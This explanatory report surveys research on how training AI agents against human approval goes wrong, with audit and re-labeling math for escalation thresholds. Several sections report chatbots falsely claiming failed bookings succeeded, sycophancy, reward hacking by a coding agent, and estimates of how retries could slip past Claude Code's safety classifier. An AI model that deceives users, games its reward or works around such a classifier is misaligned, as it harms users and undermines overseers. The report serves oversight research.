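*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback can change what people approve. The researchers used two tasks for which they knew the correct results. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the second, a model wrote programs, which the researchers checked with an average of 34 tests per problem.

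People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators for the passages had three minutes per question. The 10 evaluators for the programs, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

For the passages, the researchers trained against two reward models, one fitted to general chat preferences and one to judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on simple tests. This reward predicted an evaluator's judgments almost as well as another evaluator would. Its correlation with those judgments was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 for actual correctness.

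| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before → after | Incorrect outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After training, the incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote while failing most of the official ones. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, correctness rose but approval rose only slightly or fell, so approval can also fail to reflect a real improvement.

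*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the passage task. The training program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages, so they could reward a convincing argument but not check whether it was true.

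The three researchers reran the setting with general preferences, using full passages, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they hid the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. So the missing text was not the only reason for the original pattern. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, to imitate evaluators who can't check everything.

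Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. The programming task had a milder form of the same problem, since about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and a tight length limit may have favored dense code. The rise in error from 31.3% to 45.7% is still a valid measurement of how people judged those two models, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training would produce a similar model.

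The criticism is less reassuring for approval scorers than it sounds, because the reward model in the passage task lacked access to the facts that determined whether an answer was right, and approval scorers often do too.

### Training on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In each round they collected ratings of the current chatbot and trained it on them, so outdated labels can't explain the results.

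The scenario closest to an agent's work involved booking travel. The booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and users tended to give the chatbot bad ratings if it mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The trained chatbot played down the risks, and more users went ahead. By assumption, these simulated users enjoyed the experience and rated the chatbot higher afterwards, so here the chatbot's advice changed what users approved.

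The researchers also simulated therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot received short descriptions of its users, which suggested that this group was easily influenced. It encouraged harmful behavior in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal the harmful responses.

Making standard safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then started talking users out of booking.

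The researchers chose scenarios where they expected problems and designed the users' reactions themselves. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce these behaviors when users reward them, but not how often real users reward them.

In Meta's live test with real users, Han and colleagues compared the original chatbot with two versions trained to earn heart emojis. The more strongly optimized version did win more approval, receiving 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The milder version received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, so it only estimates quality. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the more strongly optimized one.

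The heart classifier's predictions about goodbyes had some basis in its training data. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often react at the end of a conversation. But the classifier was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chatbots in a consumer product, reports a similar problem with a model that predicts thumbs-up ratings. Users often skip the rating when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and rate only the final answer, so the model predicts higher ratings for long answers than for questions. The developers decided not to use the model as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, but they still use it to help rank candidate replies.

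The most relevant case is Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training it on users' reactions and releasing new versions as often as every five hours. At first, their system discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began producing broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. An approval log can have the same gap if it leaves out proposals that fail before they reach a person. Later, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the team had to change the reward to stop its editing rate from collapsing.

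Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real people who are trying to get work done. This is plausible when users soon notice the failure, but much less so when it stays hidden, as with the failed booking.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

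According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, the case does not show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

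OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' positive reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The user test measured approval, which was high. Testing more users would have measured approval more precisely, but it still would not have measured quality. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over behavior problems even if user tests look good. It also planned an optional early test phase in which users could give direct feedback.

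Later data suggest that the problem is not limited to one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. This suggests that a scorer trained on these ratings could favor replies that carry such risks. It doesn't prove that users approved of something harmful, because the researchers measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, and some people may want to defer to a chatbot.

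### How to measure quality as well as approval

Giving reviewers more time should help when they could find the error by looking longer. In the passage task, for example, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But Wen and colleagues did not compare time limits, so we can't tell from their experiment how much extra time would have helped. Their programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and still made more mistakes. More time won't help if the reviewer can't see the relevant facts, such as the error from the booking tool.

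Checking outcomes later has better experimental support. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping assistant. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model played the customers and supplied all these ratings.

The researchers then tested both versions with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and could learn about the products only from the assistant. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what, if anything, to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. The utility in the table is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

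| Measured with people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so no one could have told from them which assistant was better. The test was unusually easy to score because each purchase had one clear requirement and the outcome was available immediately.

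For a real agent, a developer might check whether a booking still exists a day later or whether a customer disputes a refund. Jackson and colleagues track whether Composer's edits remain in the user's code, and this measure improved by 2.28% in a live comparison. But bad code can remain because nobody has noticed the problem, and an action a reviewer rejected has no outcome to check.

Experts can estimate how many approved actions are bad by auditing a sample of them. In the example of test results and reassuring explanations, an accurate audit of 200 approved actions would find about 28 bad ones under the base policy and about 92 after best-of-16 selection. But if a problem affects only 2% of users, as in the simulated therapy conversations, a random sample of 200 users would include about four who are affected.

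The GPT-4o update is some evidence that audits can help, since a few experts sensed a problem that the other tests had missed. But they did not identify it as sycophancy, and Wen and colleagues warn that convincing errors can also mislead developers who check a few examples. Auditors therefore need information that the original reviewer lacked, such as the agent's tool calls or the results of independent tests.

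There is less evidence that recording reasons or corrections helps. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were, but this did not expose the errors. On the passage task, evaluators accepted more wrong answers with full confidence after the model was trained. The researchers leave open whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit.

Written reasons can still help an auditor by showing which claim to check. One evaluator in that experiment accepted a wrong answer because of its supporting statistics, which the model had made up. A plain approval would not have recorded that the evaluator relied on those statistics. Corrections show what the agent should have done, but people correct only the errors they notice, so a convincing bad action still enters the log as an approval.

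## What goes wrong when high-scoring actions skip human review?

Once actions that score above the escalation threshold run automatically, people judge only the actions below it. Optimization moves the agent's actions above the threshold, so the approval log soon contains no evidence about most of what the agent does. In the example of routine and unusual requests, automation goes from saving money to costing twice as much as reviewing the same actions, while the scores in the log still look perfectly calibrated. Developers can get the missing evidence by sending a random share of the automatic actions to people. This works only if the reviewers pay attention, and in a study of 1,053 paid testers, most approved a clearly dangerous command.

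### Missing labels above the threshold

Statisticians speak of selective labels when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A judge who denies bail, for example, never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on such data does not estimate P(Y | X), the quantity its users want. It estimates

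P(Y | X, D = 1)

where Y is the outcome, X is the information about the case, and D = 1 means that the decision allowed someone to observe the outcome. With an escalation threshold, Y is the person's approval, and D = 1 only for actions that score below the threshold.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small model approved the routine 90% of a coding agent's actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. In such a system, people judge only the roughly 10% of actions that the model selects for review.

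The usual statistical correction gives extra weight to labeled cases that resemble the unlabeled ones. It requires every kind of case to have some chance of being labeled. Actions scored above a fixed threshold have no chance because they skip review, and no weighting of decisions about actions scored 0.3 can provide information about actions scored 0.9.

De-Arteaga and her colleagues tried a different fix on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate, and the data show whether a child later went into out-of-home care only for the reports they investigated. For cases that call workers almost never investigated, the researchers used that consensus as the missing label. In a version of the data with partly artificial labels, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the cases that call workers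 confidently dismissed, but a test restricted to observed outcomes did not reveal this.

That repair relies on experts having judged the unlabeled cases, but automatic actions are evaluated only by the scorer. If the developer records every automatic action as an approval, the log will show 100% approval at a score of 0.9, and refitting will raise the score toward 1.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem for evaluation in general: the available data come from the decision system that the evaluator hopes to improve.

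### What automation costs in the small example

Suppose the agent receives 1,000 requests, half of them routine. As before, a review counts as a loss of 1, a wrong automatic action counts as a loss of 8, and proposals that score 0.9 run without review.

Before selection, 400 routine and 50 unusual proposals run automatically. People would have rejected 5% of the routine ones and half of the unusual ones, so 20 + 25 = 45 of them are mistakes. When the agent picks the highest-scoring of 16 candidates, 500 routine and about 407 unusual proposals run automatically. At the same rejection rates, about 25 + 204 = 229 of them are mistakes.

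| Per 1,000 requests | One candidate | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that run automatically | 450 | 907 |
| Actions among them that a person would have rejected | 45 | 229 |
| Cost of these mistakes | 360 | 1,830 |
| Cost of reviewing the same actions | 450 | 907 |
| Decisions in the review log | 550 | 93 |
| Approval rate in the log at a score of 0.3 | 30% | 30% |

Automation used to save 90 per 1,000 requests, and it now loses about 920. Nearly all of the additional mistakes come from unusual requests.

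The developer would have trouble noticing the miscalibration. The log contains only proposals that scored 0.3, and people still approve 30% of them, so the measured calibration error is zero. Routine requests no longer appear in the log because their selected proposals now almost always score 0.9. Adding the old labels does not help, because all the decisions at 0.9 date from before the optimization, when people approved 90% of those proposals.

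The share of actions that run automatically has risen from 45% to 91%, which is one symptom a developer can see without any new labels. But the share would also rise if the agent had really improved, and a developer who hopes for fewer reviews may well assume that it has.

### Auditing a random share of automatic actions

The developer can restore the missing evidence by making the threshold leaky, so that each action above it still has a known chance of going to a person. Let eᵢ be the probability that action i goes to a person. It is 1 for actions below the threshold and equal to the audit rate for actions above it. An unbiased estimate of the approval rate over all N actions is then

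(1/N) Σ yᵢ / eᵢ

where the sum runs over the actions that people reviewed, and yᵢ is again 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. An action with a 10% chance of review enters the sum one time in ten, and counts ten times when it does.

With an audit rate of 10% and best-of-16 selection, people would audit about 91 of the 907 automatic actions and approve about 68. They would also review the 93 proposals below the threshold and approve about 28. Weighting each audited action by 10 gives an estimate of (68 × 10 + 28) / 1,000, or about 71%, which is the true approval rate. Without the weights, the estimate would be (68 + 28) / (91 + 93), or about 52%, because the log contains far too many low-scoring proposals.

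Low audit rates make the estimate unstable. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) describe this drawback in *Don't Throw It Away!* for decisions such as university admissions. At an audit rate of 1%, people would check only about nine automatic actions per 1,000 requests, and each approval would count 100 times, so one approval more or less would move the estimate by 10 points.

To estimate the approval rate p of automatic actions within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the developer needs about

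n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

audits. For p = 0.75 and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0025, or about 290. Fewer would do if the only question is whether automation still pays. With 100 audits the margin is about 8.5 points, which usually suffices to show that a rate of 75% lies below the threshold of 87.5%.

The audit rate determines how many wrong actions run before enough evidence is collected. At a 10% rate, collecting 290 audits takes about 3,200 requests, during which about 660 wrong actions run. At 50%, it takes about 640 requests, and about 73 wrong actions run. It therefore makes sense to audit heavily just after the agent changes and less once the results look stable.

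Auditing an action before it runs offsets at least part of the review cost, because the reviewer can block a harmful action. Before optimization, each audit costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so a 10% audit rate would reduce the savings per 1,000 requests from 90 to 81. After best-of-16 selection, each audit prevents an expected loss of about 2, which exceeds the review cost. An audit after the action runs can't prevent the loss, although the auditor can then examine the consequences.

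Deciding whether to stop auditing is similar to a problem in Wei's *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), where a decision maker, such as a lender, learns the outcome only after accepting a case. Wei cites earlier work by Kilbertus and colleagues, who showed that a fixed cutoff can leave all later policies worse than they need to be, whereas some randomness lets the decision maker learn the best one. In Wei's model, if later rewards count for less than present ones, the best policy can be to stop accepting cases, and so stop learning, after enough bad results. If all periods count equally, the best policy always keeps a positive chance of observing an outcome. Wei assumes that the success rate never changes, but an agent's approval rate can change with every round of optimization, which makes it harder to justify ending the audits.

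### Splitting the audits by score and request type

In the small example, an audit that pooled both kinds of proposal would show an approval rate of about 75% at a score of 0.9. The developer would then have to send everything to review, as with the refitted scorer that had no access to the request type. Auditing the two kinds separately would show rates of 95% for routine proposals and 50% for the others, so routine proposals could keep running automatically.

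Estimating the approval rate to within 5 points takes about 73 audits for routine proposals and 384 for unusual ones, because rates near 50% are the hardest to estimate. A random sample of 290 audits would include about 130 unusual proposals, giving a margin of error of nearly 9 points for them. That is still precise enough to show that their approval rate, at 59%, is far below the threshold.

Splitting the audits by type helps even if the developer wants only the overall rate. If each type's share of the audits matches its share of automatic actions, the mix no longer varies by chance, so about 213 audits give the same 5-point margin as 290 drawn without regard to type.

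Real scorers produce a continuous range of scores, and developers should divide that range into bins as well. Optimization concentrates actions near the top of the range, so a single bin for everything above the threshold would mix the scores the agent used to produce with the ones it produces now. But too many bins would leave too few audits in each. Developers also have to know which request types matter, and in the small example the scorer couldn't distinguish them.

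Random audits often miss rare disasters. If 290 audits turn up no case of a particular error, its true rate could still be about 1%. If an error affects one automatic action in a thousand, 290 audits would miss it about three times in four.

### Adjusting the threshold round by round

Audits measure the error rate at the current threshold, but the agent or its users may change their behavior when the threshold moves. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for lowering a threshold gradually while keeping the error rate under a limit α throughout. Applied to approvals, the error rate R(λ) is the share of all requests on which a wrong action runs automatically when the threshold is λ.

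The procedure starts with the safest threshold, at which people review everything. In each round, the developer collects n labeled cases under the current threshold λ_old and calculates, for each lower candidate λ,

error rate on these cases if the threshold were λ + c + τ(λ_old − λ)

The developer then moves to the lowest λ for which the sum is at most α. The term c allows for sampling error. The last term, which grows with the size of the step, allows for the reaction to the new threshold. The developer stops when a step becomes too small to be worthwhile.

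Suppose α is 5%, c is 1 point, τ is 0.3 and the current threshold is 0.95. If a threshold of 0.90 would have let through mistakes on 2% of last round's requests, the sum is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.045. This is below α, so the developer may lower the threshold to 0.90. If a threshold of 0.88 would have let through mistakes on 2.5%, the sum is 0.056, which is above α, so the developer may not lower it that far yet.

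The central assumption is that when the threshold moves by a distance d, the distribution of losses moves by at most γd, measured by the earth mover's distance. If τ is at least γ, the last term covers any increase in errors that this shift can cause. Li and colleagues also assume that the loss changes continuously with the threshold and never rises when the threshold becomes stricter. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the error rate stays at or below α in every round. The final error rate is also no more than a chosen amount below α, so the procedure does not end up needlessly strict. This guarantee is stronger than convergence to a stable scorer, since a stable scorer may be useless. But γ is usually unknown, so the developer has to choose τ from knowledge of the field.

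The researchers tested the rule in simulations with real credit data. A model predicted each applicant's risk of serious payment trouble, and applications with a low predicted risk went through automatically. Like an agent that finds overrated actions, simulated applicants who could qualify by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 did so, without becoming any better at paying.

With 2,000 labels per round and α set at 30%, the rule kept the error rate within the limit whenever τ was at least 1.38, the researchers' calculated upper bound for γ. It also worked with τ at 0.5. As τ was lowered further, the failure rate rose above the permitted 10% somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2, so the guarantee was cautious in this case. The limit on the error rate was lenient, given that about 43% of the applicants in the data had payment trouble. A second simulation controlled the average of the worst 10% of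 losses in data where only 6.4% of applicants had such trouble. It needed 10,000 labels per round because most cases involved no loss and so didn't help determine where to set the threshold.

The rule is hard to apply to an optimized agent because it needs labels for a representative sample of each round's cases, including those that ran automatically, and selective labeling leaves those cases unlabeled. Random audits would have to supply the missing labels, well over 290 of them.

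The rule also protects only against changes that the threshold causes. An agent that retries until a proposal clears the threshold reacts to where it is set, but an agent using best-of-n selection picks the same proposals wherever the threshold lies, and the danger comes from increasing n. In the small example, raising n from 1 to 16 increases mistakes from 4.5% to 22.9% of requests while the threshold stays at 0.875, so the protective term is zero. A cautious developer would return to full review after each round of optimization and lower the threshold again from there.

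Even then, moving a threshold cannot make a scorer better at distinguishing good actions from bad ones. If the limit were 10% of requests, the only acceptable threshold in the small example would send everything to review. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure sometimes does this.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic has replaced most approval prompts with a classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in this mode unless the user or organization chooses otherwise. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. People therefore make far fewer decisions per hour of Claude's work.

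Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes a system in which file reads and edits inside the user's project run without a check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a language model that decides whether to block them. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. A slower second stage runs only on the actions the first stage flags, reasoning about each one before making the final decision.

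The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. This prevents optimization from making bad actions look acceptable through reassuring explanations, though a misleading action could still get through.

| Error rates published in March 2026 | First stage alone | Both stages |
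|---|---|---|
| Blocked actions in 10,000 from ordinary internal use (false alarms) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed actions among 52 real ones that overstepped the user's wishes | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed actions among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but causes more misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorize overwriting its history.

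With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also come only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those actions are also harder for the classifier to detect, its true miss rate is higher than the measured rate.

Auto mode's classifier gives a yes-or-no answer rather than a calibrated probability, so users can't set a cutoff based on how bad each kind of error would be for them. They also can't tell from the published error rates alone how likely an allowed action is to be dangerous, because that also depends on how often the agent attempts dangerous actions. If one attempted action in 1,000 were dangerous, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate would mean that about one allowed action in 5,900 is dangerous. If training made dangerous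 attempts ten times as common, the same error rates would mean about one in 580.

### How well do people do the same job?

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with human review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real consequences.

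The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed, so combining the two would have caught 943, hardly more than auto mode alone. The testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

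The testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The result doesn't mean that careful reviewers would miss 86% of dangerous commands. In the March post, Anthropic warned against using auto mode in place of careful review for high-stakes infrastructure. But the gap is very large, and an approval scorer usually learns from reflexive clicking.

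Audits that arrive as ordinary prompts can also miss most bad actions. Suppose careful reviewers would reject 25% of the automatic actions, as in the small example after selection, but the auditors catch only 13.6% of those. An audit of 290 actions would then find about 10 rejections instead of 73, and the estimated approval rate would be 97% instead of 75%. The margin of error would not reveal the problem, because it covers only random sampling error. Auditors need to work outside the stream of prompts, with time to investigate and without seeing the score. Developers can also plant actions they know to be bad, as the vendor did, to measure how many the auditors catch.

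Anthropic's data from real use also favor auto mode, but less conclusively. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allow this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was as serious as damaging a production system, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will look worse simply because they involve more dangerous work.

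### Does Claude learn to get past the classifier?

In its March engineering post and August announcement, Anthropic does not mention using the classifier's verdicts to train Claude. If the company did use those verdicts as a reward, the published miss rates would no longer be reliable.

Mild selection happens even within a session. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and tries something else. Its instructions tell it to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

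Suppose an agent ignored those instructions and kept proposing equally dangerous variants, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of the first three gets through would be 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%. Real misses are probably not independent, since a classifier that detects what makes one variant dangerous will often detect it in the next, so the true figure could be much lower. Estimating it would require testing whole sequences of attempts as well as single actions.

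## Which actions should people label again, and how often?

Random audits can show that an optimized agent's scores have become too high, but to correct the scorer, the developer has to refit it on new labels. The most useful labels are for actions that the optimized agent favors, because samples from the base policy rarely contain the overrated actions that optimization makes common. In experiments with language models, a few rounds of re-labeling reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. There is less evidence about when to start a new round, since researchers have mostly followed a fixed schedule without testing alternatives. These experiments scored text or research proposals, so they provide only indirect evidence about approval scorers.

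### The re-labeling loop

Re-labeling repeats four steps:

1. Run the current agent on a set of requests and record the actions it proposes.
2. Have people approve or reject these actions, preferably without seeing the scores.
3. Refit the scorer on the new decisions, usually together with the old ones.
4. Optimize the agent against the refitted scorer, and return to step 1 with the new agent.

After step 4, nobody has checked the refitted scorer on the new agent's actions, so a developer should finish with a round of labeling rather than optimization.

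*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the same loop for language models trained on preferences between two answers. To show why one batch of labels is not enough, it cites a training run by Bai and colleagues that moved more than 25 nats from the starting policy. At 25 nats, a typical answer from the trained model is e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times as likely under that model as under the starting model. This ratio overstates the problem somewhat, because it compares exact wordings and a scorer can learn from similar answers. Still, a log of the starting model's answers may bear little resemblance to what the trained model writes.

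### An early version with human labelers

Bai and colleagues updated their chatbot roughly weekly for about five weeks in 2022 and collected 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness. In each round, they added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new preference models on the combined data, and used those to train new chatbots. Their preference models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there. A chatbot trained to score highly produces more responses in that range for people to compare.

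Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, which would also make the new data less varied. To counter this, the researchers let crowdworkers talk to several versions of the chatbot at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

The final chatbot was better than one trained without the weekly data, but it had also learned from more comparisons and with better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test, training chatbots on two data sets of equal size. One contained about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the initial model. The other contained about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from best-of-n selection (usually with n = 16), and 15,000 from the weekly chatbots. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the mixture, so the source of the labels mattered as well as their number. The test can't separate the effect of the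 weekly updates from that of best-of-n.

Predicted preferences still didn't match actual preferences after the weekly updates. The final preference model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons from the initial model, but only 67% of those from the weekly chatbots. Better answers are harder to tell apart, so later rounds may need more labels to make the same progress.

### What to keep from one round to the next

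Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds and varied how much each round reused from earlier ones. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, used in place of human labelers, labeled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the scorers had 70 or 160 million. The researchers repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

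| Choice | Options they compared | Most robust option |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Latest round only; a sample of constant size from all rounds; all labels pooled | All labels pooled |
| Scorer | Latest only; average or lowest score from all rounds' scorers; one scorer with averaged weights | Latest only, trained on pooled labels |
| Starting policy | Base policy; latest policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights | Base policy |

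When the researchers pooled labels and started again from the base policy, the gap between the scorer and the simulated judge shrank each round. In the first round, the judge's scores fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. In the fourth, they stayed positive at that distance however the researchers combined the labels. But most methods improved little after the third round, and every configuration still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

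Pooling helped partly because it provided more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the latest batch. When the sample size was held constant, labels from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest batch alone. Pooling is still the sensible default, since the old labels already exist. Combining small scorers from different rounds did no better than using the latest one. With larger scorers, taking the average or lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling all the labels.

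The choice of starting policy had a more lasting effect. When each round continued from the latest policy, a policy that overoptimized in the second round did not recover. The judge's average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the scorer had new labels. The policy's answers had become less varied by then, which left training with few better answers to reinforce. Blending the weights improved the average result over successive rounds, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting from the base policy avoids this problem but discards anything useful the agent had learned. All the models were small, and the simulated judge applied the same standards throughout, whereas human reviewers might tire or change theirs.

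Pooling needs more care when the scorer has to report a probability. In the example of routine and unusual requests, 1,000 decisions from before selection include 450 at a score of 0.9, of which 405 are approvals. If people then label 1,000 proposals chosen by best-of-16, about 907 score 0.9, and people approve about 679 of them. If the scorer can't see the request type, refitting on both batches gives a score of

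(405 + 679) / (450 + 907) ≈ 80%

People approve only 75% of the current agent's proposals at that score, so the old labels keep the predicted approval rate 5 points too high. A developer can avoid this by training the scorer on all the labels and then fitting Platt scaling's two parameters on only the latest labels.

### When refitting does not remove the error

Fresh labels can also fail to correct the scorer. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study how an agent's actions shape the next version of its reward model. For each action, they calculate how the refitted model would change if that action became slightly more common in the data. An agent that took this into account would maximize

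current score + the action's effect on future scores

If the scorer minimizes squared error, the effect of an action is −(s − q) times a factor that measures how much a change in its score changes the scores of the agent's other actions. This factor is usually positive for similar actions. When it is positive, overrated actions (s > q) have a negative effect, because people will label them and future scores will drop, so a farsighted agent would have a reason to avoid them.

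Standard training leaves out the second term, so the agent moves toward whatever the current scorer overrates. Gauthier and colleagues show that refitting the scorer on the resulting data can reinforce its errors, a failure they call alignment collapse. In their tests with small networks, this was particularly likely when the scorer was too simple to represent what people want. The scorer in the message example was also too simple. It could fit only a straight line, so it swung between rating short messages higher and rating long ones higher, even with unlimited fresh labels.

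The proposed remedy adds the missing term to training as a penalty. It prevented the collapse in simulations and improved a 1-billion-parameter language model's answers. The theory behind it assumes a strongly convex loss, as does the convergence theorem for repeated refitting. If the same kind of error keeps recurring after refitting, a developer should therefore consider giving the scorer more information or a larger model before paying for more labels.

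### Which distribution to sample from

Re-labeling is expensive, so *How to post-train on a surrogate* asks how to choose a small number of outputs for experts to label. In the notation for approvals, the developer draws actions from a distribution ρ, collects decisions on them, refits the scorer to get new scores s′, and optimizes the agent against s′. The regret measures how much worse the resulting policy is than one trained on the true approval probabilities q, with both judged by average approval minus the KL penalty. The paper proves that

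regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var(q − s′)

The variance measures how much the refitted scorer's error varies across actions drawn from ρ. The coverage factor C is the largest value of π(a)/ρ(a) for any action a and any policy π on a path between the policy trained on s′ and the one trained on q. C is large if optimization can make a rarely labeled action common.

The bound contains a variance because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the optimized policy. The policy can therefore have zero regret even if every score is 0.2 too high. A developer who uses an escalation threshold still has to check calibration separately.

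The earlier example of rare bad actions shows why the source of the labels matters. These actions made up 1% of the base policy's actions and scored 0.95, although people rejected all of them. With β = 10, they grew to 60% of the optimized agent's actions. If the agent were trained on the true approval probabilities instead, they would almost disappear. Suppose the refitted scorer's outputs could be anywhere between the old scores and the true probabilities.

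| Source of the actions to label | Bad actions among them | Coverage factor |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1% | 60 |
| Optimized agent | 60% | 2.5 |
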